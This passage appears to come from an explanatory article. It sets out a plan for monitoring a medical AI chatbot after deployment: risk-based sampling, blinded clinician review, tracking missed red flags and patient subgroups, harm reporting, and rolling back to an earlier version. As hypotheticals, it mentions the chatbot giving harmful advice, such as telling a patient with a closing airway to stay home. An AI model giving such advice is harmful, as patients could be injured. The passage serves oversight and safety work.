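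Choosing conversations by risk greatly reduces the number of reviews needed. Suppose a filter selects the 5% of conversations that mention symptoms such as swelling or chest pain, and these contain 80% of the harmful advice. If the harm rate in this group rose from 8% to 16%, about 120 reviews would be nearly as good for detecting the rise as 2,000 random ones. The developer still needs a smaller random sample to find harm that the filter misses.

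### A monitoring plan

1. Log the exact version of everything behind each answer, including the weights, prompt, retrieved documents and safety filter. Without this, nobody can tell which update caused a problem.

2. Have clinicians review both random and high-risk conversations, without knowing which version produced them. A monthly check with a 5% false alarm rate has a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year, so an alarm should first lead to a second, larger sample, unless the harm is severe.

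3. Count missed red flags separately. A transcript in which nobody mentions the blood pressure pill may look fine, so reviewers should also record whether the model asked about medicines. Follow-up calls and emergency department records can reveal cases that the transcripts don't.

4. Track patient groups separately. A group that makes up 5% of users contributes only 100 conversations to a sample of 2,000, with one harmful case expected even after the rate has doubled. More frequent events give an earlier warning. If the model used to ask 80% of patients in a group about medicines and now asks 60%, about 40 conversations are usually enough to notice.

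5. Give patients and staff a simple way to report harm, and pass serious cases on to the regulator where the law requires it. A low number of reports is little comfort. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* found 1,841 reports for all the AI devices on the FDA's list up to July 2025, or about 1.5 for each device summary it analysed, and someone has to connect an injury to the software before reporting it.

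6. Keep the previous version ready to run, and decide in advance who may switch back to it, including at night. One clear case of a patient told to stay home with a closing airway should be enough to pause an update. Switching back doesn't undo what the faulty version has already stored, so the developer also has to check the facts it wrote to patients' long-term memory and remove its conversations from the data for the next round of retraining.
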